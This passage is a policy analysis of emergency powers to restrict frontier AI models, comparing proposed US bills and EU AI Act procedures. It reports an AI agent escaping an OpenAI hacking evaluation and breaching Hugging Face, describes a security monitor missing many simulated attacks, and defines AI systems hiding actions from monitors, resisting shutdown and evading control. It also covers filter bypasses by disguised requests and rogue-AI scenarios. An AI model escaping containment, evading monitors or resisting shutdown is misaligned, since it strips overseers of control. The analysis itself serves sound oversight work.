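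To affect private copies, a government would have to control the chips they run on. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security proposed AI chips that work only with a valid authorisation, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries would also have to coordinate to put the technology in all cutting-edge chips, and chips already sold without it would be unaffected. The power would be very broad, because whoever controlled the authorisations could stop any program on those chips.

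So no narrow measure removes a published model, and the broad one does not yet exist at the necessary scale. Officials would probably do better to protect the likely targets, as CNAS suggests for hacking abilities that have spread to more people. If a published model is good at breaking into hospital networks, the government can help hospitals repair their networks.

Stolen weights call for a different response, because the danger comes from the thief's copy, not the developer's service. Switching off Fable 5 for its customers would not affect a copy on someone else's server. The narrow measure is to seize that server or cut it off, which requires finding it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists model theft among the incidents that still "lack clear detection, attribution, or remediation pathways". An order to the developer should concern how it protects its weights,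 as *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also recommends to governments.

A theft could still justify some limits on the hosted model. CNAS explains that closed models used to be hard to jailbreak because attackers could not see their internal parameters. A thief can see them, and could use the stolen copy to develop jailbreaks that others could use on the developer's service. Tighter filters and closer monitoring would be the natural first response, since the developer still controls the service.

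### Models inside the company, and agents outside it

If only a developer's staff use a model, an agency has no customers to cut off, but it could still require the company to limit access to named employees, disconnect the model from the internet, or record everything the model does. Zhang and colleagues include restrictions on internal access in their list of emergency responses. Export law restricts internal access only crudely, because it sorts employees by nationality, which is a weak indicator of who might misuse a model.

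Officials may not know that the model exists. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Axios that unreleased models can be misused inside a company or leak to adversaries. She suggests assessing each company's most capable models every quarter instead of waiting for a release. A check at release would have come too late for the unreleased models that found weaknesses in internet cryptography this year.

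Restricting staff access will not be enough if the model itself may be interfering with the company's controls. The access limits and logs run on systems the model might have altered, so the company would have to stop running the model until it had checked those systems.

The finest control is possible over agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser or a company's accounts. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can halt a single request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. It also blocks the credentials that the agent needs to reach other systems.

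These switches are useful only if someone notices the problem in time. After its agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted a rule that staff who receive an alert must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before that breach. Anthropic's test results are less encouraging. Across ten trials of 40 simulated attacks, its monitor caught 8 every time, caught 12 in only some trials, and missed 20 every time.

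If an agent has copied itself elsewhere or holds credentials that its operator doesn't know about, the operator can't stop it alone. Cloud companies would have to suspend the computers it uses, and the owners of the systems under attack might have to disconnect them. An order addressed only to the developer would then be too narrow.

### Hospitals and defenders who rely on the model

Al Carns, a British MP, said UK hospitals were using Fable 5 when it went offline, according to Nolan. For users like these, a sudden shutdown is itself a safety problem.

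If only some requests are dangerous, the developer can block those and send them to a weaker model, as Anthropic now does. If an update introduced the fault, the developer can restore the previous version. Officials can also exempt users who depend on the model, as the Commerce Department did on 26 June. But that exemption covered Mythos 5 only for listed American institutions, so it didn't help a hospital in Britain. A list drawn up before any emergency, with identities already checked, could include smaller and foreign users and take effect on the first day.

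Exempting hospitals would be a mistake if the danger were to the hospitals themselves. If somebody had tampered with a model so that it occasionally recommended the wrong dose of a drug, the users who depend on it most would have the greatest need to stop using it. Officials would have to withdraw it from all of them and help them switch to something else.

Shutting down a model also takes it away from cyber defenders as well as attackers, so it makes networks safer only if attackers lose more than defenders do. Attackers who can break rules, buy stolen accounts or use foreign models may find a substitute sooner than a hospital's security team can get approval for one. A narrower order that lets verified defenders keep access avoids this problem, though it makes their accounts more attractive to steal.

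### Research on emergency measures

Most research on AI emergencies concerns loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidents from cases where an AI deliberately works against human control, and proposes different responses to each.

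An accident might involve many agents that react to each other faster than people can intervene. For these cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic interruptions set up in advance and designed to reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange. Disconnecting the agents from each other usually ends the problem. A hostile AI would adapt to each response, so officials would need to plan a series of increasingly strong measures. They would start with closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, then cut off networks and computing power, and finally shut down electricity and production.

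At the top of that series, Gruetzemacher would accept catastrophic damage to society to prevent an existential outcome, such as human extinction. This shows a weakness in the balancing step of the proportionality test. If the possible harm is human extinction, even a tiny probability of it can seem to justify any measure, including one based on a mistaken alarm. Officials would therefore need to meet a minimum standard of evidence before weighing harms, and that standard should rise with the damage the response would do.

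Vermeer, at the research organisation RAND, looked at the extreme case of a rogue AI spread around the world. He examined three options that the United States could in theory carry out alone at short notice: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI built to hunt the rogue system. None is sure to work, and all could badly hurt people with no connection to the AI.

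Officials need to know what to target before they can take narrow measures. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue agents, and working out who or what was responsible emerged as a key need. Until officials know which model is behind an attack, they can only act against every likely model or wait.

Some of the preparation is ordinary administrative work. Zhang and colleagues describe Chinese guidelines, updated in September 2025, that sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They note that China's rules mostly address harmful content and security rather than catastrophes. But a published severity scale gives officials and companies a shared starting point, which the US government and Anthropic did not have in June.

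### Starting broad and narrowing with the facts

Officials have good reason to doubt that narrow orders will hold, because people can get around each kind of limit:

- A limit on one developer sends attackers to a competitor.
- A developer can release a slightly changed model that the order does not name.
- Users can disguise a forbidden request, as Amazon's researchers did when they asked for a repair instead of a security inspection.
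- Attackers can borrow or steal the account of an approved user.
- A fixed end date tells attackers how long to wait.

A filter's success rate can also make it seem safer than it is. If a filter stops 99 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting through at least once. The developer can reduce that chance by suspending accounts that keep setting off the filter, so a limit on capability works much better when combined with monitoring.

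Narrow orders also take time to design. Officials may not know on the first evening which requests are dangerous, who is making them or whether other models have the same fault.

But this justifies a broad order only while the facts are missing. A statute could let officials begin with a broad order and require them to narrow it on a schedule. They might have three days to name the dangerous capability and a week to say which users can safely have access again, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless they renewed it. For the June order, those deadlines would have fallen on 15 June, 19 June and 12 July. The department first relaxed its order on 26 June. The schedule would have force only if any restriction that officials had not justified by its deadline ended automatically.

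Rasser's timetable instead begins with a 72-hour review and puts the temporary order afterwards, so officials know more when they write it. That suits a suspected fault that nobody seems to be exploiting. If attacks are already under way, three days is too long to wait, and the review should take place while a short, broad order is in force.

If orders expire automatically, a slow investigation could put a dangerous model back in use. Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment before eliminating the threat restores the conditions that existed before. The Atlantic Council would allow renewal only with new evidence, but a model that has been switched off produces very little, so an effective shutdown could end for lack of evidence. Officials should be able to renew an order by showing that the original danger remains and explaining what they have done to investigate it.

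A schedule also cannot make an order narrower than the developer's controls allow, as the nationality rule showed in June. Governments could require frontier developers to show, before a release, that they can turn off one capability, return to an earlier version, and cut off everyone except a list of verified users. These controls would be equivalent to Gruetzemacher's circuit-breakers, and regular drills would show whether they work.

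The main drawback of verifying users is the risk to privacy, because it requires collecting identity documents, and a database of millions of them would be worth stealing. A developer could keep that database much smaller by asking for documents only from people who want the riskiest capabilities. Someone who uses the model for translation would not have to prove who they are, and an order against the model's hacking abilities would not need to affect them.

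## Proposed US laws compared by trigger, decision-maker and recourse

Since June, members of Congress have introduced three bills that would let officials stop a frontier model or hold back its release, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft. None has become law. Each would give officials a power they lacked in June, one designed for dangerous models. The proposals differ on how bad the danger must be, who decides, and what a company can do if the decision is wrong.

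### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July.

The bill applies to a company only if its system took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It would have to be able to shut the system down or cut off a particular user or pattern of use. The department would also consider requiring milder controls, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

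Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which can be any of four things:

- A system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

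Once the Secretary determines, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that an incident has occurred, he can order the company to take "proportionate" action, up to a full shutdown. Defying the order could cost the company $20 million a day, and other violations could cost $2 million a day.

Only the last kind of incident requires any harm. A system that hid one trivial action from its monitor would qualify, so the word "proportionate" is almost the only limit on what the Secretary could order. However, the Secretary could act only after an incident had happened, even if a disaster seemed likely. Misuse of an obedient model would usually trigger the power only after the deaths or damage had reached those figures.

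The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and he has five days to decide. If he does not reply, the request is denied. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court and no standard for judging the order. The order stays in force during the Secretary's reconsideration and has no expiry date. The Secretary must send Congress a report on his determination but does not have to give the company written reasons. The company must tell users about the order and how it may affect them, which no other bill is known to require.

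### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) addresses harm before it happens. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on the same day as Lieu's bill. Section 8 lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue.

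To be catastrophic, a risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- It gives help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
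- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill defines "imminent" only as "present or impending", with no number of days and no probability.

The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. He must first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he explains in writing why the danger is too imminent to do so. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and he cannot issue a second one on the same facts. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and he can renew it repeatedly, with a new finding each time.

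The bill deals with several of the complaints about June. An order can cover only certain users, purposes or channels of access. It must state what would end it and describe any repair that would be enough. The company can ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing he has to hand over all the information he relied on and prove his case. Congress gets a copy of the order within three days.

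Court review is weak because no court may review a provisional order until a final order follows, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary withdraws the provisional order or lets it lapse, no court will decide whether it was lawful. The Secretary may also choose the hearing officer, and must publish final orders but not provisional ones.

The largest developers would have to hire independent verifiers licensed by the government. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary (Office of Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

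On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version. The original would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the revision would preserve stricter state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the revision would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, and none of those reported so far concerns the emergency power.

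### Review by the NSA before release

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before their first release and after any substantial modification. Developers would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

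A review would last 30 days, and the government could extend it by another 30. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Commerce Department would decide by regulation which models the bill covers.

On the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Josh Gottheimer objected that voluntary testing "lacks real teeth" (Office of Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). His bill would legally require the 30 days of access that the order makes voluntary.

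A plan from Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would go much further. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewed every 10 years, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. The plan is still an outline and does not define "AI company".

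### Anthropic's draft and the Senate's

Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would decide whether to suspend a model. The Commerce Department would have to ask the federal district court in Washington for a suspension, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The judge could grant it only if there was an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its creator's control. No other department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

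The harm threshold is almost the same as the FRONTIER Act's, but the list of causes is shorter. As reported, the list would not cover a model that helped someone make a nerve agent. Developers could choose evaluators from a government register and pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that identified an imminent threat would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

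Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have also drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks. The News International mentions the bill but gives none of its terms, so it cannot be compared with the others.

### Two designs from commentators

Besides a written finding, 48-hour notice to Congress and a 30-day expiry, the Atlantic Council article proposes dividing responsibility among three government bodies. CAISI would evaluate models, BIS could restrict a model only on a written CAISI finding, and CISA would supply threat information. The article also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if their disclosures can lead to an order, so its thresholds for review would not depend on what companies volunteer.

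Rasser proposes a new agency, with CAISI as its technical core. The agency would review models for 30 days before release. If a credible, acute threat appeared later, it could hold a 72-hour emergency review and then issue a temporary order, choosing from his graduated list of remedies. Independent experts would have to validate the finding, and the agency would have to give the company a written determination within 30 days.

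In the table, "not stated" means a published bill or article does not address the point, and "not reported" means news accounts of a bill do not mention it.

| | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act | Anthropic's draft | Written-finding plan | New review agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident that has occurred | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A planned release or substantial modification | Imminent threat on the same scale, from one of three causes | Broad, ongoing harm | A planned release, or a credible, acute threat |
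| Evidence | A determination by the Secretary | A preliminary determination, then a written finding | The NSA's review | Not reported | A written CAISI finding | An independently validated finding |
| Decision-maker | Homeland Security Secretary | Commerce Secretary | NSA | A federal judge | BIS | The agency |
| Notice before an order | Not stated | Yes, unless the danger is too close | Not reported | Not reported | Yes, length not stated | Not stated |
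| Time limit | None | 45 days, then 90, renewable | 30 days, plus 30 | Not reported | 30 days, renewable with new evidence | 72 hours for the emergency review, 30 days for the written determination |
| Appeal | To the Secretary, then the D.C. Circuit | A Commerce hearing; a court only after a final order | Not reported | Not reported | Yes, body not stated | Court review, procedure not stated |
| Coverage gaps | Structured tests; dangers that have not yet caused an incident | Smaller or scattered harms; models below 10^26 operations | Internal use; faults found after release | Smaller harms; other causes | Unreleased models; harm that has not begun | Internal use not stated |

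### The June order under each design

Homeland Security could not have issued the June order under the Kill Switch Act, because Amazon's researchers found the bypass by testing, Fable 5 did what they asked, and nobody reported deaths or damage. The revenue test is also awkward. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it had earned nothing in 2025. If the bill means revenue from that system alone, it would cover no new model in its first year, but if it means revenue from all of a company's large systems, Anthropic would qualify. The department could settle this when it updates the definitions by rule, as the bill requires.

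Under the FRONTIER Act, the result would depend on how much of Mythos's hacking ability the bypass unlocked. The bill is unclear on whether Anthropic could rely on its best evidence, that weaker public models could do the same things. Help with a cyberweapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", and help that a competitor's public model also provides is arguably available. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only when the source is something other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model. That suggests the drafters did not want developers to excuse their own models by pointing to their competitors' models.

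If Lutnick had issued a provisional order on 12 June and Anthropic had used every remedy the same day, he would have had to answer a request to cancel the order by 26 June and decide the hearing by 12 July, and the order would have lapsed by 19 July. Because he withdrew the real order on 30 June, no court could have reviewed it. But he would have had to state on the first day what Anthropic had to do to end the order, and to cancel it once Anthropic had done so. He could not lawfully have kept the models off while he bargained for promises about future ones.

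Under Gottheimer's bill, the NSA would have reviewed Fable 5 before its launch. To be sure of releasing the model on 9 June, Anthropic would have had to submit it by 10 April, allowing for the extension. The NSA would have had a formal way to ask for stronger safeguards, but it might still have missed the bypass, as the government's pre-launch tests apparently did. If the regulations counted a new classifier as a substantial modification, the repair might have needed its own review.

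Anthropic's draft would have required the Commerce Department to go to a judge that Friday. The department would probably have lost on the published evidence, because nobody has described facts that point to a billion dollars of damage or 50 casualties. Secret evidence about the suspected China-linked group might have changed the outcome.

The Atlantic Council author thinks the restriction might still have happened under the proposed rules. That seems unlikely if officials had to find "broad, ongoing harm", because they were worried about attacks that had not started. The rule would also need to cover imminent harm to allow action before an attack.

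Under Rasser's plan, an emergency review that began on Friday evening would have ended on Monday evening, 15 June, the day Anthropic's staff met Commerce officials. Fable 5 would have stayed on sale over the weekend. Rasser accepts that nobody can fully evaluate a frontier model in 72 hours, but the reviewers would only check one reported bypass against the results of the pre-release review.

### The breach of Hugging Face

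In July an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 21 July, about a week after Hugging Face reported the breach, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable unreleased model, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. OpenAI had been running an internal evaluation that measures models' hacking ability by prompting them to attempt complex attacks. The agent escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

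Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI's announcement, but the bill may not cover this breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that one of the models was unreleased. The bill defines red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults) as taking place in a controlled environment, so Homeland Security could argue that the exception ended when the agent escaped. OpenAI could answer that this was still "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The sponsors could fix this by ending the exception as soon as a test affects someone else's computers, and by covering unreleased models.

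The 15-day reporting period is also too long for a case like this. If OpenAI first learned of the breach when Hugging Face reported it, its report would have been due about eight days after its public announcement. The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the bill. Under that bill, loss of control over a model is reportable even if it causes no harm.

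The FRONTIER Act also covers internal use, and the breach fits two of its three causes, since the agent evaded control and carried out a cyberattack. But the Commerce Secretary could act only against an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. He could argue that an agent able to break into Hugging Face might break into a hospital or a power company next. OpenAI could answer that it had ended the test. The bill would otherwise suit the case well, because the Secretary could forbid OpenAI to run such tests without specified safeguards, such as a sealed network.

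Anthropic's draft lists escape from control as one of the three causes, but a judge would still have to apply the same harm threshold. Gottheimer's bill would not yet have required a review of the unreleased model. The Atlantic Council plan covers public access to models already on the market, so it would not apply to a laboratory test. Rasser's agency might have been able to open an emergency review, but it may have had no earlier results for an unreleased model.

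### Whether an agency or a judge should decide

An agency can act within hours, knows more about the technology than a judge does, and can see secret intelligence. But its officials may have quarrelled with the company or want to look decisive. A judge usually has no such interest, and has to hear some evidence before anyone loses access. A judge who had seen the Pentagon's case against Anthropic beforehand could have questioned the supposed backdoor.

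A court order is an incomplete safeguard, though. In an emergency, the judge may hear only the government's side. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's other designation based on a few ambiguous incidents, and a judge who deferred that much would approve most requests. What the government must prove may therefore matter more than who decides. Anthropic's draft sets a high threshold for harm, but news accounts do not report how certain the judge would have to be that it had been met.

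The other objection is delay. A judge can issue an emergency order the day it is requested, but lawyers still have to write down the evidence and find witnesses, which could take a day or two when an attack is already under way.

Under American wiretap law, officials can start listening without a judge's permission in certain emergencies, but they must apply for it within 48 hours and stop if the judge refuses. A similar rule in June would have let Lutnick send his letter on Friday but required him to apply to a court by Sunday evening. This compromise looks better than either bill's approach. The FRONTIER Act already requires the Secretary to send Congress the basis for an order within three days, so giving it to a judge one day sooner would add little work. The company would get an outside decision within days, while under the bill it could wait up to 45 days and could not challenge the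 facts in court.

### Review before release and CAISI's capacity

The best argument for reviewing a model before release is that an emergency order comes too late once the weights are published. This argument is weaker for hosted models.

Rasser gives three more reasons for prior review. The review can run alongside tests developers already do, so it adds less delay than it seems to. Companies can plan for a scheduled review but not for a sudden shutdown. Official approval might also help American companies sell abroad, much as the government's security standard for cloud services made those services easier for agencies to buy.

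Review delays every covered model because a few may be dangerous. Sixty days is a long wait in an industry where a model can lose its lead within weeks, and a review can still miss a fault. An agency that relies only on emergency powers avoids that delay but has no prior knowledge of the model when something goes wrong.

If the agency misses its deadline, Gottheimer's bill would allow the release, as De Mooy also recommends, so officials could not block a model by doing nothing. But an overworked agency would also let dangerous models through by missing deadlines, and Congress could weaken the law just by cutting the agency's budget.

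CAISI would have trouble meeting such deadlines now. Rasser writes that it has about 30 staff and has received a total of about $30 million since 2024, while its British counterpart spends roughly ten times as much. It also has no confirmed director, according to the Atlantic Council. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year. Rasser supports $100 million, along with higher pay, staff on loan from the NSA and the national laboratories, and secure computers for classified work.

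If, hypothetically, five developers each submitted eight models or major updates a year, CAISI would have 40 reviews to do. At 30 days each, it would have about 3.3 under way at any time (40 × 30 / 365), with roughly nine staff for each. If every review took the full 60 days, it would have 6.6 under way and fewer than five staff for each, even if nobody did any other work. CAISI has experience from more than 40 completed evaluations, but a legal decision on whether a company may sell its product needs more care than a voluntary test.

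Congress may also give CAISI more to do. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI systems are automating AI research and ask developers for internal figures. The FRONTIER Act would move much of the testing to private verifiers. Gottheimer doubts the verifiers can replace the government, because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. His own bill relies on the NSA, which has the clearances but would work in secret.

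### How much harm should be necessary

A high threshold protects companies and their customers from shutdowns over small faults. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft set it at 50 casualties or $1 billion, the same figures as in SB 53, California's law on frontier models. At that level, though, officials could not act on a great deal of harm. If criminals used a model to commit 20,000 separate thefts of $100,000 each, the loss would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the FRONTIER Act's threshold. An attack on one hospital that killed five patients would not reach it either.

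Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed private verifiers, supports the FRONTIER Act and wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". *Congress moves at tech pace* similarly argues that the government would learn about many incidents but could act only on very large ones.

The FRONTIER Act uses one threshold for every remedy, so the Secretary would have to find that a catastrophe is imminent before ordering even a mild remedy such as closer monitoring. A better law would let the Secretary order a repair or extra monitoring on modest evidence, and keep the high threshold for taking a model away from its users.

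The Kill Switch Act has the opposite fault. Its lowest triggers involve no harm, yet they could support anything from a brief slowdown to a permanent shutdown. A court would have to decide what "proportionate" means with very little guidance from the text.

A high threshold can also encourage officials to use other powers against lesser dangers. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act is meant to be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model, but only when the official acts because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In June, officials feared that foreign military intelligence would use the models. If Lutnick described a danger that way again, or called it serious but not catastrophic, he could argue that the bill did not apply and send another "is informed" letter. A judge might reject this as a pretext, but the bill still gives officials a reason to try. The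 Kill Switch Act does not restrict officials' other powers.

Anthropic's draft reportedly has a broader ban on action by other agencies. The ban would probably close that route but leave nobody in the federal government able to suspend a dangerous model below the threshold. Congress could avoid both problems by requiring any order based on what a model can do to be issued under the new law, and by allowing mild remedies for lesser dangers.

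### Capture and Anthropic's interest in its own draft

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the companies it regulates. An AI agency would be especially vulnerable because it would need to hire from a few companies that pay far more and know more about their own models. Rasser replies that the June order was itself a kind of capture, because a company's private report to a cabinet secretary prompted it and nobody independent checked the report. That is a fair criticism of the order, but a permanent agency dominated by the industry could do harm for much longer.

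His safeguards are fixed and staggered terms for the agency's leaders, limits on moving between the agency and the industry, several competing evaluators, funding from Congress instead of industry fees, and a date on which the agency expires unless Congress renews it. Jayapal's charter authority would rely on fees from the companies it oversees.

Private verifiers have a similar weakness. A company that chooses and pays its own verifier may prefer a lenient one, as happened with the credit-rating agencies that banks paid to rate risky mortgage securities before 2008. The FRONTIER Act has rules on conflicts of interest and would require the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved proved unsafe and it had not warned of the fault. But the bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one reason to be careful.

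A regulator can also serve the politicians who appoint it. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary for AI Security, but the Commerce Secretary would appoint that official and could ignore their advice. The Atlantic Council's plan has the same problem because BIS and CAISI are both part of the Commerce Department. As Commerce Secretary, Lutnick would be in charge of both the evaluators and the enforcers if he wanted to punish a company. Rasser's proposal for fixed terms would do more to prevent such abuse, as would involving a judge.

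Reporters have objected that Anthropic, a company subject to the law, drafted the conditions for using it. The draft would help Anthropic by making a shutdown rare, putting a judge between the company and an administration it has fought in court, and overriding some state laws. An Anthropic spokesperson called the policies "sensible" and consistent with the framework the company had already published.

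The objection is a good reason to read the draft with suspicion, but it does not show which clauses are bad. Two members of Congress from different parties chose nearly the same harm threshold, and any competitor would get the same protection from the judge. The shorter list of causes and the ban on every other agency deserve more suspicion, because they limit the government most and the case for them is weakest. Anthropic may have thought the listed causes were the most likely to lead to disaster, but a company like it would also gain if officials could not act on the others.

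Industry influence on the other bills is harder to judge. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, notes that a lobbying group founded by firms including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI praised a report from the AI task force Obernolte led with Lieu. Such praise is weak evidence of industry capture, since companies also praise rules they merely find tolerable. The Kill Switch Act also has supporters with a stake in it, mostly groups that campaign for stricter AI laws.

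### The bills after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Lau and colleagues put their lead at 259 seats to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress begins on 3 January, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to start again.

Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before that date. The bill is still in the House Homeland Security Committee, but his position has improved because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November. Moran, his Republican partner, now co-chairs a new AI safety caucus with more than two dozen members from both parties.

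The FRONTIER Act probably won't pass this year. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined AI package in December. At the end of November Trahan was still rewriting the bill, and according to Politico she may go ahead without Obernolte. Gottheimer's bill went to two House committees only last month.

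The larger Democratic majority may make it easier to pass a bill that leaves state laws in place, which Lieu also wants. He opposes treating federal standards as a ceiling and is drafting another bill, which covers testing, audits and disclosure. Any version will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

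## The European Union's powers over AI models and the recourse against them

The European Union already has a power over dangerous AI models, while Congress is still debating whether to create one. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has imposed duties on the developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to investigate those developers, order corrections and impose fines only on 2 August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press. The Commission has not yet restricted a model, so the text of the law is the main evidence of what it could do in an emergency.

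The Commission and the member states share enforcement of the Act (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*), but the Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. Under Article 55, the developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

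### From a request for information to a withdrawal

| Step | What the Commission needs first | What it can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | A need to check compliance | Documents and answers by a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | Access to the model, including source code |
| Mitigation (Article 93) | An evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" | Changes that reduce the risk |
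| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | A judgement that this is "necessary and appropriate" | Limits on the model's availability, or its removal |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach, after a hearing | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

*Article 91* of the EU's AI Act requires each information request to state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a misleading answer. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office must consult a board of member states' representatives before it evaluates a model, and the European Commission may appoint outside experts to conduct the evaluation. A formal warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts is one of the main reasons to start an evaluation.

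Before any of the first four steps, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. Under Article 93, if the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Anthropic's promises to the US Commerce Department in June served a similar purpose, but the Commission would have to make a developer's promises binding through a formal decision, which a court could review.

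Under Article 93, the Commission needs an evaluation before it can ask a developer to fix a model to reduce a systemic risk, but oddly, the article sets no such condition for the most severe measure, withdrawing the model from the European market. A developer reading the Act could not tell what finding would lead to a withdrawal.

Article 93 also provides only for "requests", but Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring one. ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz* estimates that the maximum for OpenAI would be a little under €400 million, based on its 2025 figures. That is a serious sum, though a developer with a very profitable model might decide to pay it and fight in court.

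### An emergency power in the procedural rules

Articles 91 to 93 do not mention emergencies. The Commission addressed them on 20 July in its rules of procedure for these cases, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Before opening a case that could lead to a fine, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. This requires both an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a *prima facie* infringement, meaning that the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

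A developer might test a model thoroughly, build strong safeguards and report every fault, and the model could still prove dangerous. The Commission could ask the developer to withdraw the model under Article 93, but it could not use the emergency power, because nobody would have broken a rule and so the second condition would not be met.

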